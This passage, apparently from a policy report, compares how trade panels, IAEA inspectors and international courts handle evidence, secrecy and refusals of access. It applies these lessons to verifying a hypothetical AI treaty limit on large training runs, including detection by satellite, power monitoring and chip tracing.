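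At that point A would be better off than at the International Court of Justice, where it would have to rule out the innocent explanations itself. Before a trade panel, B has to choose an explanation and support it. B would also decide how much to reveal. It could start with the customer bills and disclose the training logs only if the panel found the bills unconvincing. It would not have to hand over M's weights to answer a claim about the size of the run, because M's origin is a separate claim that needs its own prima facie case.

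B might still prefer to say nothing and lose. A trade panel that finds a breach recommends that the state bring its conduct into line with the agreement, usually within about 15 months, and it doesn't normally order payment for past harm. For an undeclared training run, that could mean only having to file the missing notice. A company with valuable secrets in its logs might prefer that to revealing them, so the treaty would need a stiffer remedy for the shifting burden to give B much reason to open the logs.

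## How nuclear inspectors reach a finding of non-compliance

A government that won't answer inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can be in breach for that reason alone, because it has promised in advance to declare its nuclear material and cooperate with inspections. In a trade dispute, by contrast, a government that stays silent before the panel mainly risks losing the case.

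Most states made this promise under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Each party without nuclear weapons makes a standard agreement with the IAEA, declares all its nuclear material and describes the plants that handle it. The IAEA's checks on these declarations are called "safeguards".

The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises accept much less inspection. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the Agency's conclusions about them for 2024 covered only material in selected facilities. The United States and China, the most likely parties to a dispute over AI, are among the five and have never accepted the full system.

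### Taking stock of uranium and plutonium

Inspectors check a plant's declaration much as an auditor checks a warehouse. They compare the plant's books with their own measurements and calculate, for each period:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The answer is hardly ever exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. The Agency therefore has to decide how large a loss matters and how soon it must notice one. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount from which a state could make a first bomb: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. (Uranium-235 is the form that sustains a chain reaction, and uranium counts as highly enriched when it makes up at least 20% of the total.)

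Inspectors have timeliness goals for detecting a loss of nuclear material: one month for highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, three months for plutonium still inside used fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center explains that these goals are meant to roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts.

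Stocktaking alone cannot reliably detect small thefts at large plants. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and its measurements have a standard error of 1%, or 80 kg. To keep false alarms down to 5%, inspectors must ignore any apparent loss smaller than 1.65 standard errors. To catch 95% of real thefts as well, the stolen amount must be at least 3.3 standard errors, which is 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities of 8 kg each. Detecting the theft of a single significant quantity with the same confidence would require a standard error of about 2.4 kg, or 0.03%, which is far smaller than such a plant can achieve. The Agency therefore also uses seals, cameras and surprise visits.

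Checks on declared material do not find material that a state never declared. In 1991 inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a secret enrichment programme, some of it at a site they visited regularly. The International Atomic Energy Agency responded by adopting environmental sampling. An inspector wipes cotton cloth over walls, floors and equipment, and laboratories search the cloth for particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The composition of a single particle can reveal how far the uranium was enriched, and even thorough cleaning often leaves a few particles behind.

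### Four possible results

The Agency checks whether a state's declaration is correct and complete, according to UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute. A declaration is correct if the items it lists are accurate, and complete if the state left out nothing it had to declare. The possible findings differ in whether they cover correctness, completeness or both, and in who makes them.

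| Result | Meaning | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| No indication of diversion | The declared material is still in peaceful use | The Agency's staff |
| Broader conclusion | All the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, with no sign of any undeclared | The Agency's staff |
| Not able to verify | The Agency cannot confirm that nobody diverted material to weapons | The Board of Governors |
| Non-compliance | The state has broken its safeguards obligations | The Board of Governors |

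The staff publish the first two results in a yearly report. They can draw the broader conclusion only for states that have accepted an Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. A state can lose this conclusion without being accused of a breach. In the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), the staff could no longer draw it for one state that had previously received it.

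Inspectors report a suspected breach to the Director General, who informs the Board. Directors General have usually described the facts and let the Board decide whether to call them "non-compliance". The Board consists of 35 governments and decides by a simple majority of those voting for or against, so abstentions don't count.

The IAEA's Board can report a state to the UN Security Council by two legal routes. Article XII.C of the Agency's Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance. Paragraph 19 of the standard safeguards agreement allows a report, but does not require one, if the Agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". Before using paragraph 19, the Board must give the state every reasonable opportunity to offer reassurance. The Arms Control Association's *Defining Noncompliance* describes both routes as ways of reaching a non-compliance finding. Keeping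 them separate is clearer, because Article XII.C concerns what a state did, while paragraph 19 concerns what inspectors could not establish. Neither provision sets a standard of proof.

### North Korea's three dates

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. In its first declaration, the government reported that it had separated plutonium from used fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors then took swipe samples at the laboratory in Yongbyon where the work had taken place.

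Plutonium contains a natural clock. One of its forms, plutonium-241, slowly turns into another element, americium-241, and half of it does so in 14.3 years. Separating plutonium from used fuel removes the americium and so sets the clock to zero. After *t* years,

americium-241 ÷ remaining plutonium-241 ≈ 2^(t/14.3) − 1

Inspectors can estimate when plutonium was separated from spent fuel by measuring the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241, which is about 5% one year after separation, 10% after two years and 16% after three. Samples from Yongbyon pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, whereas North Korea had declared only one, in 1990.

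That was excellent evidence that the declaration was false, but it didn't show how much plutonium North Korea had. Inspectors hoped to learn more from two sites in American satellite pictures that seemed to hold nuclear waste. North Korea called them military sites and kept the inspectors out. The Director General formally demanded a special inspection in February 1993, and in March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the Board voted 28 to 2, with four abstentions, that North Korea was in non-compliance and that the Agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. The Security Council asked North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

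### Syria's missing reactor

On 6 September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian province of Deir al-Zor. Syria cleared the ruins and built a new one on the site. When the Agency's inspectors visited in June 2008, they found particles of processed natural uranium. Syria said that the destroyed building had been an ordinary military one and that the uranium came from Israel's missiles. The Agency thought the missiles were an improbable source because the particles had the wrong composition and shape.

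Inspectors also had pictures of the building and its water supply, but they could not examine the building itself because it no longer existed. In May 2011 the Agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. On 9 June the Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and the Security Council took no action.

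The fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 let inspectors test that conclusion, as it did for the chemical weapons findings. During 2024 inspectors had taken samples at three places connected with the destroyed site. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reports that the Agency confirmed the samples contained man-made uranium. On 17 July 2026, the new government wrote to the Agency about a site that Assad's government had never declared. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that inspectors verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there, and according to Al-Monitor (2026), 55 tonnes of it were fuel rods. A significant quantity of natural uranium is 10 tonnes, because a state must process it much further to make a bomb. Assad's government had therefore hidden about seven significant quantities.

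At the bombed site, inspectors saw newly uncovered cooling equipment "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor" (ABC News, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). The Agency still said only that the building was "very likely" a reactor (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*). It was firmer about the breach, saying it was "able to establish" that the former government had failed to report a reactor under construction, a fuel plant and a fuel store (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*). On 9 September 2026 the Board agreed without a vote that Syria was no longer in non-compliance.

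The 2011 finding was therefore right, although it rested on a destroyed building and a few particles. It was also incomplete, because nobody outside Syria could show where the fuel was. Inspectors had good reason to think fuel existed, since reactors need it, but they couldn't infer its location from that.

### Iran's unexplained particles

The Agency began investigating allegations of secret nuclear work in Iran in 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). The Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005, reported it to the Security Council in 2006 and closed that inquiry in December 2015. The present dispute concerns places that inspectors have been asking about since 2019.

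IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the resolution the Board adopted on 12 June 2025, relies on the Director General's conclusion that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The Agency believed Iran had stored nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 until 2018 and then moved it elsewhere. It could not tell whether the undeclared uranium had gone into declared stocks, been used up in experiments or remained hidden.

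The Board found non-compliance because Iran had repeatedly failed to cooperate, by cleaning up sites and by not giving "technically credible explanations" for the particles. It did not find that Iran had diverted uranium to a weapon, but in a separate paragraph it found that the Agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025).

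Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined in. Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, containing roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The Agency aims to verify such material every month. In early 2026, according to PBS, the Agency could not state the "size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium.

Attempts to restart inspections failed. Davenport reported in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025) that the Board asked for information about the stockpile in November 2025 and that Iran cancelled an agreement on how inspectors would return. On 10 June 2026 the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, for a resolution regretting that Iran had done nothing to remedy its non-compliance (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions*, 2026). On 9 September it voted 23 to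 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China oppose the decision and can veto any response.

Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started that day. In November 2026 the Agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

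### Can a failure to explain be a breach?

A government can arguably be found non-compliant even if nobody ever learns where undeclared uranium went. Processed uranium doesn't occur in nature, so if inspectors find it at an undeclared site, someone brought it or contaminated equipment there. The government controls the site, the staff and the old records. It has told inspectors that its declaration is complete and promised to help the Agency check. On this argument, if its explanations keep failing when inspectors test them, it has broken that promise.

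Iran objects that this process convicts a state without evidence of the real offence. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Najafi (2026), argued in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* that Article XII.C requires credible and verifiable evidence of a breach, and that the Agency has never reported the diversion of "even one gram" of material. Najafi also pointed out that the Board closed its file in 2015.

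Part of this objection is mistaken, because Article XII.C covers any non-compliance with safeguards, not only diversion. The Agency also still had to prove that the particles were there and that Iran hadn't declared the material. Only then did Iran have to give an explanation, much as a state before a trade panel must answer a prima facie case. Closing the file in 2015 doesn't settle the matter either, since the Agency believes that Iran was using the storage site at Turquzabad until 2018.

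The objection is stronger against the finding that the Agency was "not able to verify" that nothing was diverted. No state can prove that it never diverted anything, and under paragraph 19 missing evidence counts against the state. In its defence, this finding doesn't declare the state guilty. But it can lead to the same referral to the Security Council as a finding of non-compliance, and a minister reading the headline may not notice the difference between the two.

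A state may also be honestly unable to explain an anomaly. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium on Iranian equipment. Iran denied having enriched uranium that far and said the centrifuge parts had arrived from abroad already contaminated. Two years later the Agency compared the particles with parts that Pakistan had supplied for testing, and the results largely supported Iran's account. If inspectors had treated the unexplained particles as proof in 2003, they would have made a serious mistake that Iran could not have corrected without Pakistan's help.

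A state's failure to explain an anomaly should not be enough for a finding of non-compliance. The evidence of the anomaly must be solid, the state must have had time to answer, and inspectors must have tested the answer. There should also be some sign that the state is withholding information, because otherwise the rule would punish states that don't know the explanation. The 2025 case meets these conditions fairly well. Iran had six years to answer, and the Board cited inaccurate explanations and extensive cleaning of the sites. In its written reply, Iran blamed sabotage for the contamination. Sabotage could account for stray particles, but it doesn't explain why anyone would have emptied the store at Turquzabad.

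Iran has a better argument about what happened after the bombing. Najafi said that wartime conditions had made safe access "materially impossible", and noted that the Agency had withdrawn its own inspectors for safety reasons. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reported his complaint that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring reverses cause and effect. The first finding came before the war, so this argument doesn't apply to it. For the later period, it is a reasonable excuse for not opening a bombed tunnel to inspectors. It is a weaker excuse for not telling the Agency where the Isfahan plant is, which requires no visit, although a government under attack may well fear that the location would reach those choosing the next targets.

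### Does a vote make the finding political?

Najafi called the September 2026 resolution "a political tool, not a technical document". The country that led the drafting had bombed Iran, and the governments that voted had alliances and trade to consider. The sponsors' own account also shows that politics affected the timing. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), Britain, France, Germany and the United States describe reporting non-compliance as mandatory, but say that the Board delayed it for more than a year to give Iran another chance.

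The Board has also treated similar facts differently. South Korea disclosed in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, and in 2005 the Agency reported undeclared experiments in Egypt. Goldschmidt, a former head of the Agency's safeguards department, asked in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* whether the Board had found either country in non-compliance and, if so, why it had not reported them to the Security Council. He thought the meaning of "non-compliance" was still unsettled more than 35 years after the Agency adopted the standard agreement. The Board made no formal finding against either country. The amounts were small and both governments cooperated, which might justify lenient consequences but is a poor reason not to name the breach.

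None of this shows that the underlying facts are wrong. The Agency's staff write their report before the Board votes, and a government can accept the report while opposing the resolution. In Syria's case, only 17 of the 35 members voted for the finding in 2011, but the fuel rods confirmed it 15 years later. The size of the majority reflected diplomatic support and was a bad guide to whether there had been a reactor.

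An AI treaty could reduce the problem by having technical staff make the factual finding and state how confident they are in it, while governments vote only on the response. The finding might stand unless three-quarters of the governments rejected it, as a request for a challenge inspection does under the chemical weapons treaty. The staff would then come under more political pressure, since governments would no longer settle the facts by their own vote. The change still seems worthwhile, provided that the staff have secure jobs and publish their reasoning.

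### What inspectors would need in order to do this for AI

The nuclear method works because any uranium or plutonium that enters a plant must leave it, stay there or turn into something else at a known rate. A chip's calculations, by contrast, leave nothing to weigh. Inspectors could count the chips, but they would have to rely on records for what the chips had done.

Chips suit a stocktake rather well, partly because inspectors can count them exactly, whereas they can only estimate amounts of plutonium. State B would declare the type, serial number, owner and location of every advanced chip, and then report each purchase, sale and disposal. If B had the 100,000 chips of the earlier example, a "significant quantity" would be 0.8% of a year's computing, which is enough for one run of 10^25 FLOP. Detecting a discrepancy of that size would require much less accuracy than the 0.03% needed at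 the plutonium plant.

Detecting the run in time would be a bigger difficulty. Working together, the 100,000 chips could finish it in about three days, so monthly visits would come too late to stop it. The treaty's parties would have to either install equipment that monitors the chips continuously or accept that inspectors would discover some runs afterwards, by accounting for the computing time.

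Declared runs would supply the other half of the baseline. Before a large run, the company would give the site, the chips, the starting date and the planned amount of computing. Afterwards it would report the total used and give inspectors a hash of the finished weights. These details matter because inspectors can disprove only a specific statement. A laboratory could contradict North Korea's claim that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, but not a general assurance that its programme was peaceful.

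The first declaration would be the hardest to check, because B would have bought many of its chips before the treaty existed. Inspectors faced a similar task in South Africa, which had secretly built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. They spent about two years comparing its declared uranium with old operating records from the enrichment plant, and they succeeded largely because the government helped. B's sales invoices and import records could serve the same purpose if the companies had kept them.

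In the fictional dispute, model M could serve as the same kind of evidence as the uranium particle. If M appeared to have needed more than 10^25 FLOP and B had declared no run of that size, B would need to explain the discrepancy. But estimates of the computing used to make a model are much less certain than measurements of plutonium, and deriving M from State A's model might have taken far less than 10^25 FLOP. B could also answer that the company had trained M abroad or bought it from someone else. Inspectors might need a third country's help to test that answer, as with the Pakistani centrifuge parts.

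The treaty would also have to expressly require parties to explain such anomalies by a fixed date. An inspectorate could then find B in breach for ignoring its questions or for giving answers that B's own records contradicted, without deciding whether the company had trained M at the undeclared site. Without that requirement, A would still have to prove the run itself.

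## Refused access and secret intelligence

An accused state often controls the best evidence, and its accuser often has evidence it won't show. For example, State B may refuse to open its data centre, and State A may refuse to say how it learned about the training run. A court may draw an adverse inference from either refusal, which is a conclusion against the party that refused, but international judges have been slow to do so.

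### Four refusals

In the Corfu Channel case, the refusal came from Britain, the state that was suing. Albania complained in turn that the British warships' passage was "not of an innocent character" (ICJ, *Corfu Channel case*, 1949), meaning that Britain had sent them to put pressure on Albania. The navy's orders would have helped to settle this, but when the judges asked for them under Article 49, Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy. The Court declined to draw any conclusion from the refusal that went beyond what the ships had done. Their guns had been in the normal peacetime position, and the Court ruled the passage lawful. The lawyer Anthony Carty studied the orders in British archives and argued in 2004 that they cast doubt on Britain's account.

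Bosnia also failed to get the documents it wanted in its genocide case. It asked the Court to obtain unredacted minutes of the Supreme Defence Council, which directed the Yugoslav army during the war. Serbia had given the full minutes to the UN criminal tribunal in The Hague, but the public version had passages blacked out. Serbia objected that the minutes were military secrets, and the Court never demanded them. In 2007 the Court said that Bosnia already had plenty of evidence from the tribunal, and that it had noted Bosnia's suggestion that the Court might draw its own conclusions. Vice-President Awn Al-Khasawneh dissented, arguing that the hidden passages could reasonably have been expected to help answer the central questions.

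That criticism is fair. Because the Court never asked for the minutes, Serbia never had to refuse an order, and Bosnia got neither the documents nor an inference. Fuller versions came out in the later trial of General Momčilo Perišić and showed in detail how Belgrade paid and supplied the Bosnian Serb army, which the Court had already accepted in general terms. The hidden passages might therefore not have changed the result, but the judges couldn't have known that in 2007.

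Trade judges have stated their powers more clearly but have hardly been bolder in using them. In Canada – Aircraft (1999), Brazil claimed that Canada was subsidising exports of regional jets. The panel asked on what terms a Canadian government lender had financed a sale to an American airline. Canada refused to answer because it thought the panel's rules for protecting business secrets were too weak. The panel drew no adverse inference from the refusal. The Appellate Body let that decision stand but said it might well have decided differently. It also explained that a refusal is one of the facts from which a panel may draw inferences, and that an adverse inference is not a punishment. In a dispute over wheat gluten the next year, it added that a panel must weigh the refusal together with all the other facts.

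Myanmar refused to cooperate with UN investigators and then told the International Court of Justice (ICJ) that their record was incomplete. The Gambia replied that Myanmar had caused the gaps itself, as Opinio Juris recounted before the judgment. Myanmar also argued that The Gambia had "failed to meet its burden of proof", according to DVB's *Myanmar tells International Court of Justice Gambia has not proven Rohingya genocide* (2026). The ICJ's *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2026) addresses the burden of proof separately, in paragraph 79. It discusses Myanmar's non-cooperation much later, in paragraphs 128 to 131, at the end of the section on how much weight the evidence deserves. This order suggests that the judges saw obstruction as affecting the weight of the evidence, not as a reason to shift the burden of proof to Myanmar.

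The Court also found that Myanmar had violated the January 2020 order to preserve evidence, according to the IIMM, the UN's investigative mechanism for Myanmar. Such a finding is valuable because it doesn't depend on guessing what the lost records contained. The Gambia accused Myanmar's army of destroying evidence to hide the scale of the killing, and cited expert projections of more than twice the UN mission's figure of 10,000 deaths, according to The Standard's *Gambia accuses Myanmar of hiding genocide evidence* (2026). The Court found that there were at least 10,000 deaths. Destroying records may suggest that a state had something to hide, but A would still need a figure for the compute used to show that a run exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

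### When silence supports an inference

A refusal is informative only if guilty states are much more likely to refuse than innocent ones. In the earlier worked example, the chance of a breach after one alarm was 49%. Suppose 90% of violators would refuse to open a military data centre, but 60% of innocent states would also refuse, to protect military secrets. B's refusal then multiplies the odds of a breach by only 1.5, which raises the chance from 49% to 59%.

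Suppose the inspectors offer to look only at how much computing the site did, and to do it on B's premises. If 90% of violators would still refuse, but only 10% of innocent states would, a refusal multiplies the odds of a violation by nine and raises its probability to about 90%. Without the alarm, the same refusal would raise it from 5% to just 32%. A fact-finder can therefore make a refusal stronger evidence by offering a safer way to answer, but a refusal alone still isn't enough to establish a violation.

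An adverse inference is reasonable if:

- the fact-finder has asked for a specific record and set a date for producing it;
- the state has the record, or had a duty to keep it;
- the record would help to settle the disputed point;
- the state could have shown it without exposing an unrelated secret;
- other evidence already points the same way.

Bosnia's request did not meet the first condition, because the Court never made the request to Serbia itself. It is less clear whether Canada's refusal met the fourth, because an innocent government might also have refused if the panel's secrecy rules really were too weak.

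A state's refusal to give access doesn't support an inference of guilt when a legitimate secret would explain it about as well. But a state shouldn't be able to establish such a secret just by classifying a file. Croatia withheld military papers from the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general. In 1997, the tribunal's appeal judges rejected any blanket right to refuse on national security grounds. They suggested that a single judge could read the papers in private, and that a state might keep back a very sensitive paper of little relevance if the responsible minister signed a statement giving the reasons. This approach is sensible because a government has to justify each secret separately, and a named official has to take responsibility for the justification.

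A state that discloses files that help its case has less excuse for withholding others as secret. Myanmar, for example, relied on its own military reports, which The Gambia called "self-serving".

### Iraq's weapons and Russia's missile

In 2003 the United States accused Iraq of hiding banned weapons, and it later accused Russia of breaking the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 km. Both accusations rested mainly on secret intelligence. The accusation against Iraq was wrong, and the one against Russia was very probably right.

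| | Iraq | Russia's 9M729 missile |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in public | Satellite pictures, intercepted calls, drawings of mobile germ laboratories | No name for the missile until late 2017, and no account of the tests until November 2018 |
| Shown in private | Tips and some documents, to UN inspectors | Details of the missile and its tests to Russia, and briefings to NATO allies |
| The accused state's answer | It had no banned weapons, and the recordings were fakes | The missile flew no more than 480 km, and the United States had broken the treaty itself |
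| What became known later | There were no stockpiles, and the main source on the laboratories had lied | Ukraine said in 2025 that Russia had fired the missile at it, once over more than 1,200 km |

Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the Iraq evidence to the Security Council on 5 February 2003, citing four human sources for the claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories. The main source, code-named Curveball, was an Iraqi engineer in Germany whom American intelligence knew almost entirely through German reports. The US Defense Intelligence Agency had already warned that another, a former Iraqi major, was a fabricator. The Council had no way to discover that some of the four sources were unreliable. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up.

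Even before the war, outsiders cast doubt on the claims they could test. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Council on 14 February that the movements in one set of Powell's pictures could just as easily have been routine. In March the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that documents the United States had given it about Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger were not authentic.

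The Russian case involved a loophole in the INF Treaty, which let a state test missiles meant to be launched from ships at any range from a fixed launcher on land. According to Dan Coats, then the US Director of National Intelligence, Russia first flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher and then less than 500 km from a mobile one. Each series of tests could pass as lawful, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile of a banned range.

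Russia displayed a launcher and a missile canister to journalists and foreign officers in January 2019, but NATO governments stayed away. They should have gone, if only to ask questions, although they couldn't have determined the missile's range from its canister. The Dutch government said that its own intelligence confirmed the American finding. This was better support than agreement alone. Several allied governments had also agreed about Iraq's weapons, partly because they relied on the same reports.

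The evidence from Ukraine favours the American account, because a missile that can fly 1,200 km fits the accusation much better than Russia's reply. But Ukraine is at war with Russia, so it is not a neutral source, and Russia could have extended the missile's range after the treaty ended in 2019.

Powell's central claims about Iraqi weapons were false, even though he showed the public far more intelligence than anyone did about Russia's 9M729 missile. The amount of disclosure was therefore a poor guide to the truth. It would have been more useful to know whether anyone outside the accusing government had tested the sources.

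### Testing evidence the accused cannot see

Closed sessions solve only part of the problem. The International Court of Justice planned to hear Rohingya victims in closed session in January 2026, according to AllMind's *Myanmar tells World Court Gambia has not proven Rohingya genocide case*. Such sessions keep out the public, but the other side's lawyers normally stay. They can therefore protect a witness from newspapers or a company from its competitors, but they would do little for an engineer whom B could arrest.

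An accuser might instead submit only the part of a document that is safe to disclose. In November 1948 the judges in Corfu Channel refused to accept a copy of an extract without the complete original document. The following month they accepted one document with conditions on its examination, but only because the other side consented, and they stated that this set no precedent. They were wise to insist on complete documents. In 2003 Powell read out an intercepted order to make sure there was "nothing there", but those words were not in the State Department's own translation of the call. Anyone with the full transcript could have spotted the difference.

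Showing the evidence to the tribunal alone protects the source better but leaves nobody to challenge the evidence. Since 1997 Britain has used special advocates in some deportation cases. These are lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and argue for the person it is used against, but generally can't discuss it with that person. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2009 that a detainee must still learn enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions. This requirement matters just as much in disputes between states. In 2008 the International Atomic Energy Agency asked Iran to explain documents about apparent weapons work, many of which it couldn't hand over because the governments that supplied them didn't allow it. Iran called the documents forgeries and complained, with some justification, that it couldn't answer documents it didn't have.

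An independent body can also collect the evidence and vouch for it. The Myanmar investigators gave both sides 40 witness statements and notes of meetings with two military defectors. They shared material only if the person who supplied it agreed and they judged that sharing it would endanger no one, and they removed identifying details where necessary. Myanmar urged the judges to be sceptical of anonymous testimony, but the judges still gave the statements considerable weight. The investigators released only a small part of their collection, which they describe as representative, so Myanmar could still object that they had chosen what to release.

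In the most promising model for AI, cleared experts from neutral countries could question A's source and examine the original intelligence. They would then report how the source knew what happened, whether anyone paid for the information, and whether A's own analysts disagreed. B would receive a summary specific enough to rebut. The experts should also look for support in commercial satellite images, company filings and other material that B can check for itself. If public records later confirm a detail from a secret source, that source is more credible, provided the source couldn't have found the detail in those records.

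### Two pleas of secrecy

B now says that the site is military and that M's weights are state secrets. A offers satellite images and an account from a source it won't name.

B's first plea may justify keeping inspectors out of the building, but not withholding the size of the run. Unless the treaty exempts military sites, B must already report any run above 10^25 FLOP. A neutral expert could read the logs on B's premises and report only whether any run had exceeded that limit, which would reveal nothing that B was entitled to hide. If B refused even this, the judges could fairly infer that the logs don't support its story of many small runs.

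The weights are different because they are valuable in themselves and the treaty does not require B to disclose them. Almost any owner would refuse to hand over a copy, so B's refusal is weak evidence of where M came from. It would be stronger evidence if B also rejected tests on isolated machines at its own site, but even then it would be relevant only to the charge of copying.

A also has to make concessions. It should supply whole, dated images, and could buy commercial ones if its own would reveal too much about its satellites. The source's account needs a harder test. Suppose the source says that a cooling failure stopped a 60-day run for six hours one night in May. A commercial heat image from that night might confirm the failure, but a cleaner at the site could have known about it. The claim that a single run lasted 60 days needs separate support, perhaps from the source's own work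 messages.

If A won't let even a cleared expert question the source, the judges should give the account almost no weight. A's remaining evidence would be B's refusal of access and pictures that could show a busy data centre complying with the agreement. The refusal would look suspicious, but A carries the burden of proof and should lose.

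## Evidence about how and where a model was trained

State A may be able to find better evidence than satellite pictures and a source it won't name, depending on the claim. A wants to show that a large training run took place. If B admits to a run, B will want to show that the run stayed within the limit. B may also want to show that the company trained model M on the data and with the code that it declared. Proving each of these claims takes more cooperation from the company than proving the one before.

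*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent "layers" of checks, any of which could in theory verify compliance by itself. The table shows how developed each layer was by late 2026.

| Layer | What it would provide | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of the code and data each chip used | Partly built, but not secure against a determined state |
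| Network taps | Logs of data passing between chips, or in and out of the site | Mostly designs, with a first pilot under way |
| Physical sensors | Readings of power, heat and radio emissions | Tests on single chips, and simulations of whole sites |
| Whistleblower programmes | Insiders' accounts | Usable now |
| Interviews with staff | Answers that inspectors can compare | Usable now |
| National intelligence | Intercepts, agents and other secret sources | In use |

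Scher and Thiergart wrote in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that physical inspections can also begin immediately, but they thought most other methods needed years of research. Shih and colleagues, who sort the field into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, found in November 2026 that the tools still vary in maturity. The main change since 2024 is that researchers have begun to measure error rates.

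### Did a large run take place?

A doesn't need B's permission to look for the building. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that cooling equipment usually reveals a data centre. A site with 10,000 chips like Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2022, gives off about 10 megawatts (MW) of heat and needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look odd beside such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. One program for searching satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed every one below. Koopmanschap and Barten give no figure for how often it mistook other buildings for data centres.

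The run in this dispute would need a site well above that size. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that 20,000 H100s draw about 32 MW, as much as 26,000 American homes. B could hide them inside a steel mill or refinery that already uses several times as much power. But the United States has only about fifty industrial sites that large, and if B has no more than that, inspectors could visit them all.

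B could instead spread the run over hundreds of small sites, which satellites would miss but electricity records might reveal. Parshall calculates that even 16 chips draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, some twenty times as much as an average household. The power company in British Columbia used similar records to find cannabis growers at some 4,000 sites, each stealing about that much electricity, and it cut the theft by more than 80%. An inspectorate with access to the records could use this method, but a foreign government such as A mostly couldn't, because the records are in B.

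Chip purchases are easier to follow from abroad. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has located the buildings for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million chips may be untraceable. The run needed 20,000 chips, or 2% of that number. Purchase records could therefore show that B's company had enough chips, but a lack of records could not show that B had no other chips.

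With good pictures and sales records, A could probably prove to a high standard that the data centre exists and roughly how big it is, but it would still have little more than suspicion about what the chips were doing.

#### The rhythm of training

Rapid changes in a site's electricity use might distinguish training from answering customers' questions, although its average use doesn't. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a fairly regular rhythm. Customers' requests arrive at random and produce no such rhythm.

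In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) noted that nobody had published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) published one that October in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Their program needs a meter on the site's supply that takes at least two readings a second. It detected at least 96% of training runs that nobody had tried to hide, with false alarms in 1% of innocent cases. They then tested eight ways of hiding a run. The most effective concealed the training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but the program still detected at least 87% of such runs within a day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale tests, an operator hiding a run needed 93% to 267% more computing to produce an equally good model.

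If 5% of cases involve a breach, as in the earlier worked example, a 96% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would make a breach 83% likely after one alarm. That would meet the clear and convincing standard. But Kimpson and colleagues tested the program only on simulated data centres, and they warn that other equipment with a regular cycle can trigger it. Their simulated innocent site also used most of its power to serve customers, with a few small training jobs in the background. B says its site was full of small training runs, so the 1% false-alarm rate may not apply to it. For now, an alarm would justify an inspection but not a finding of breach.

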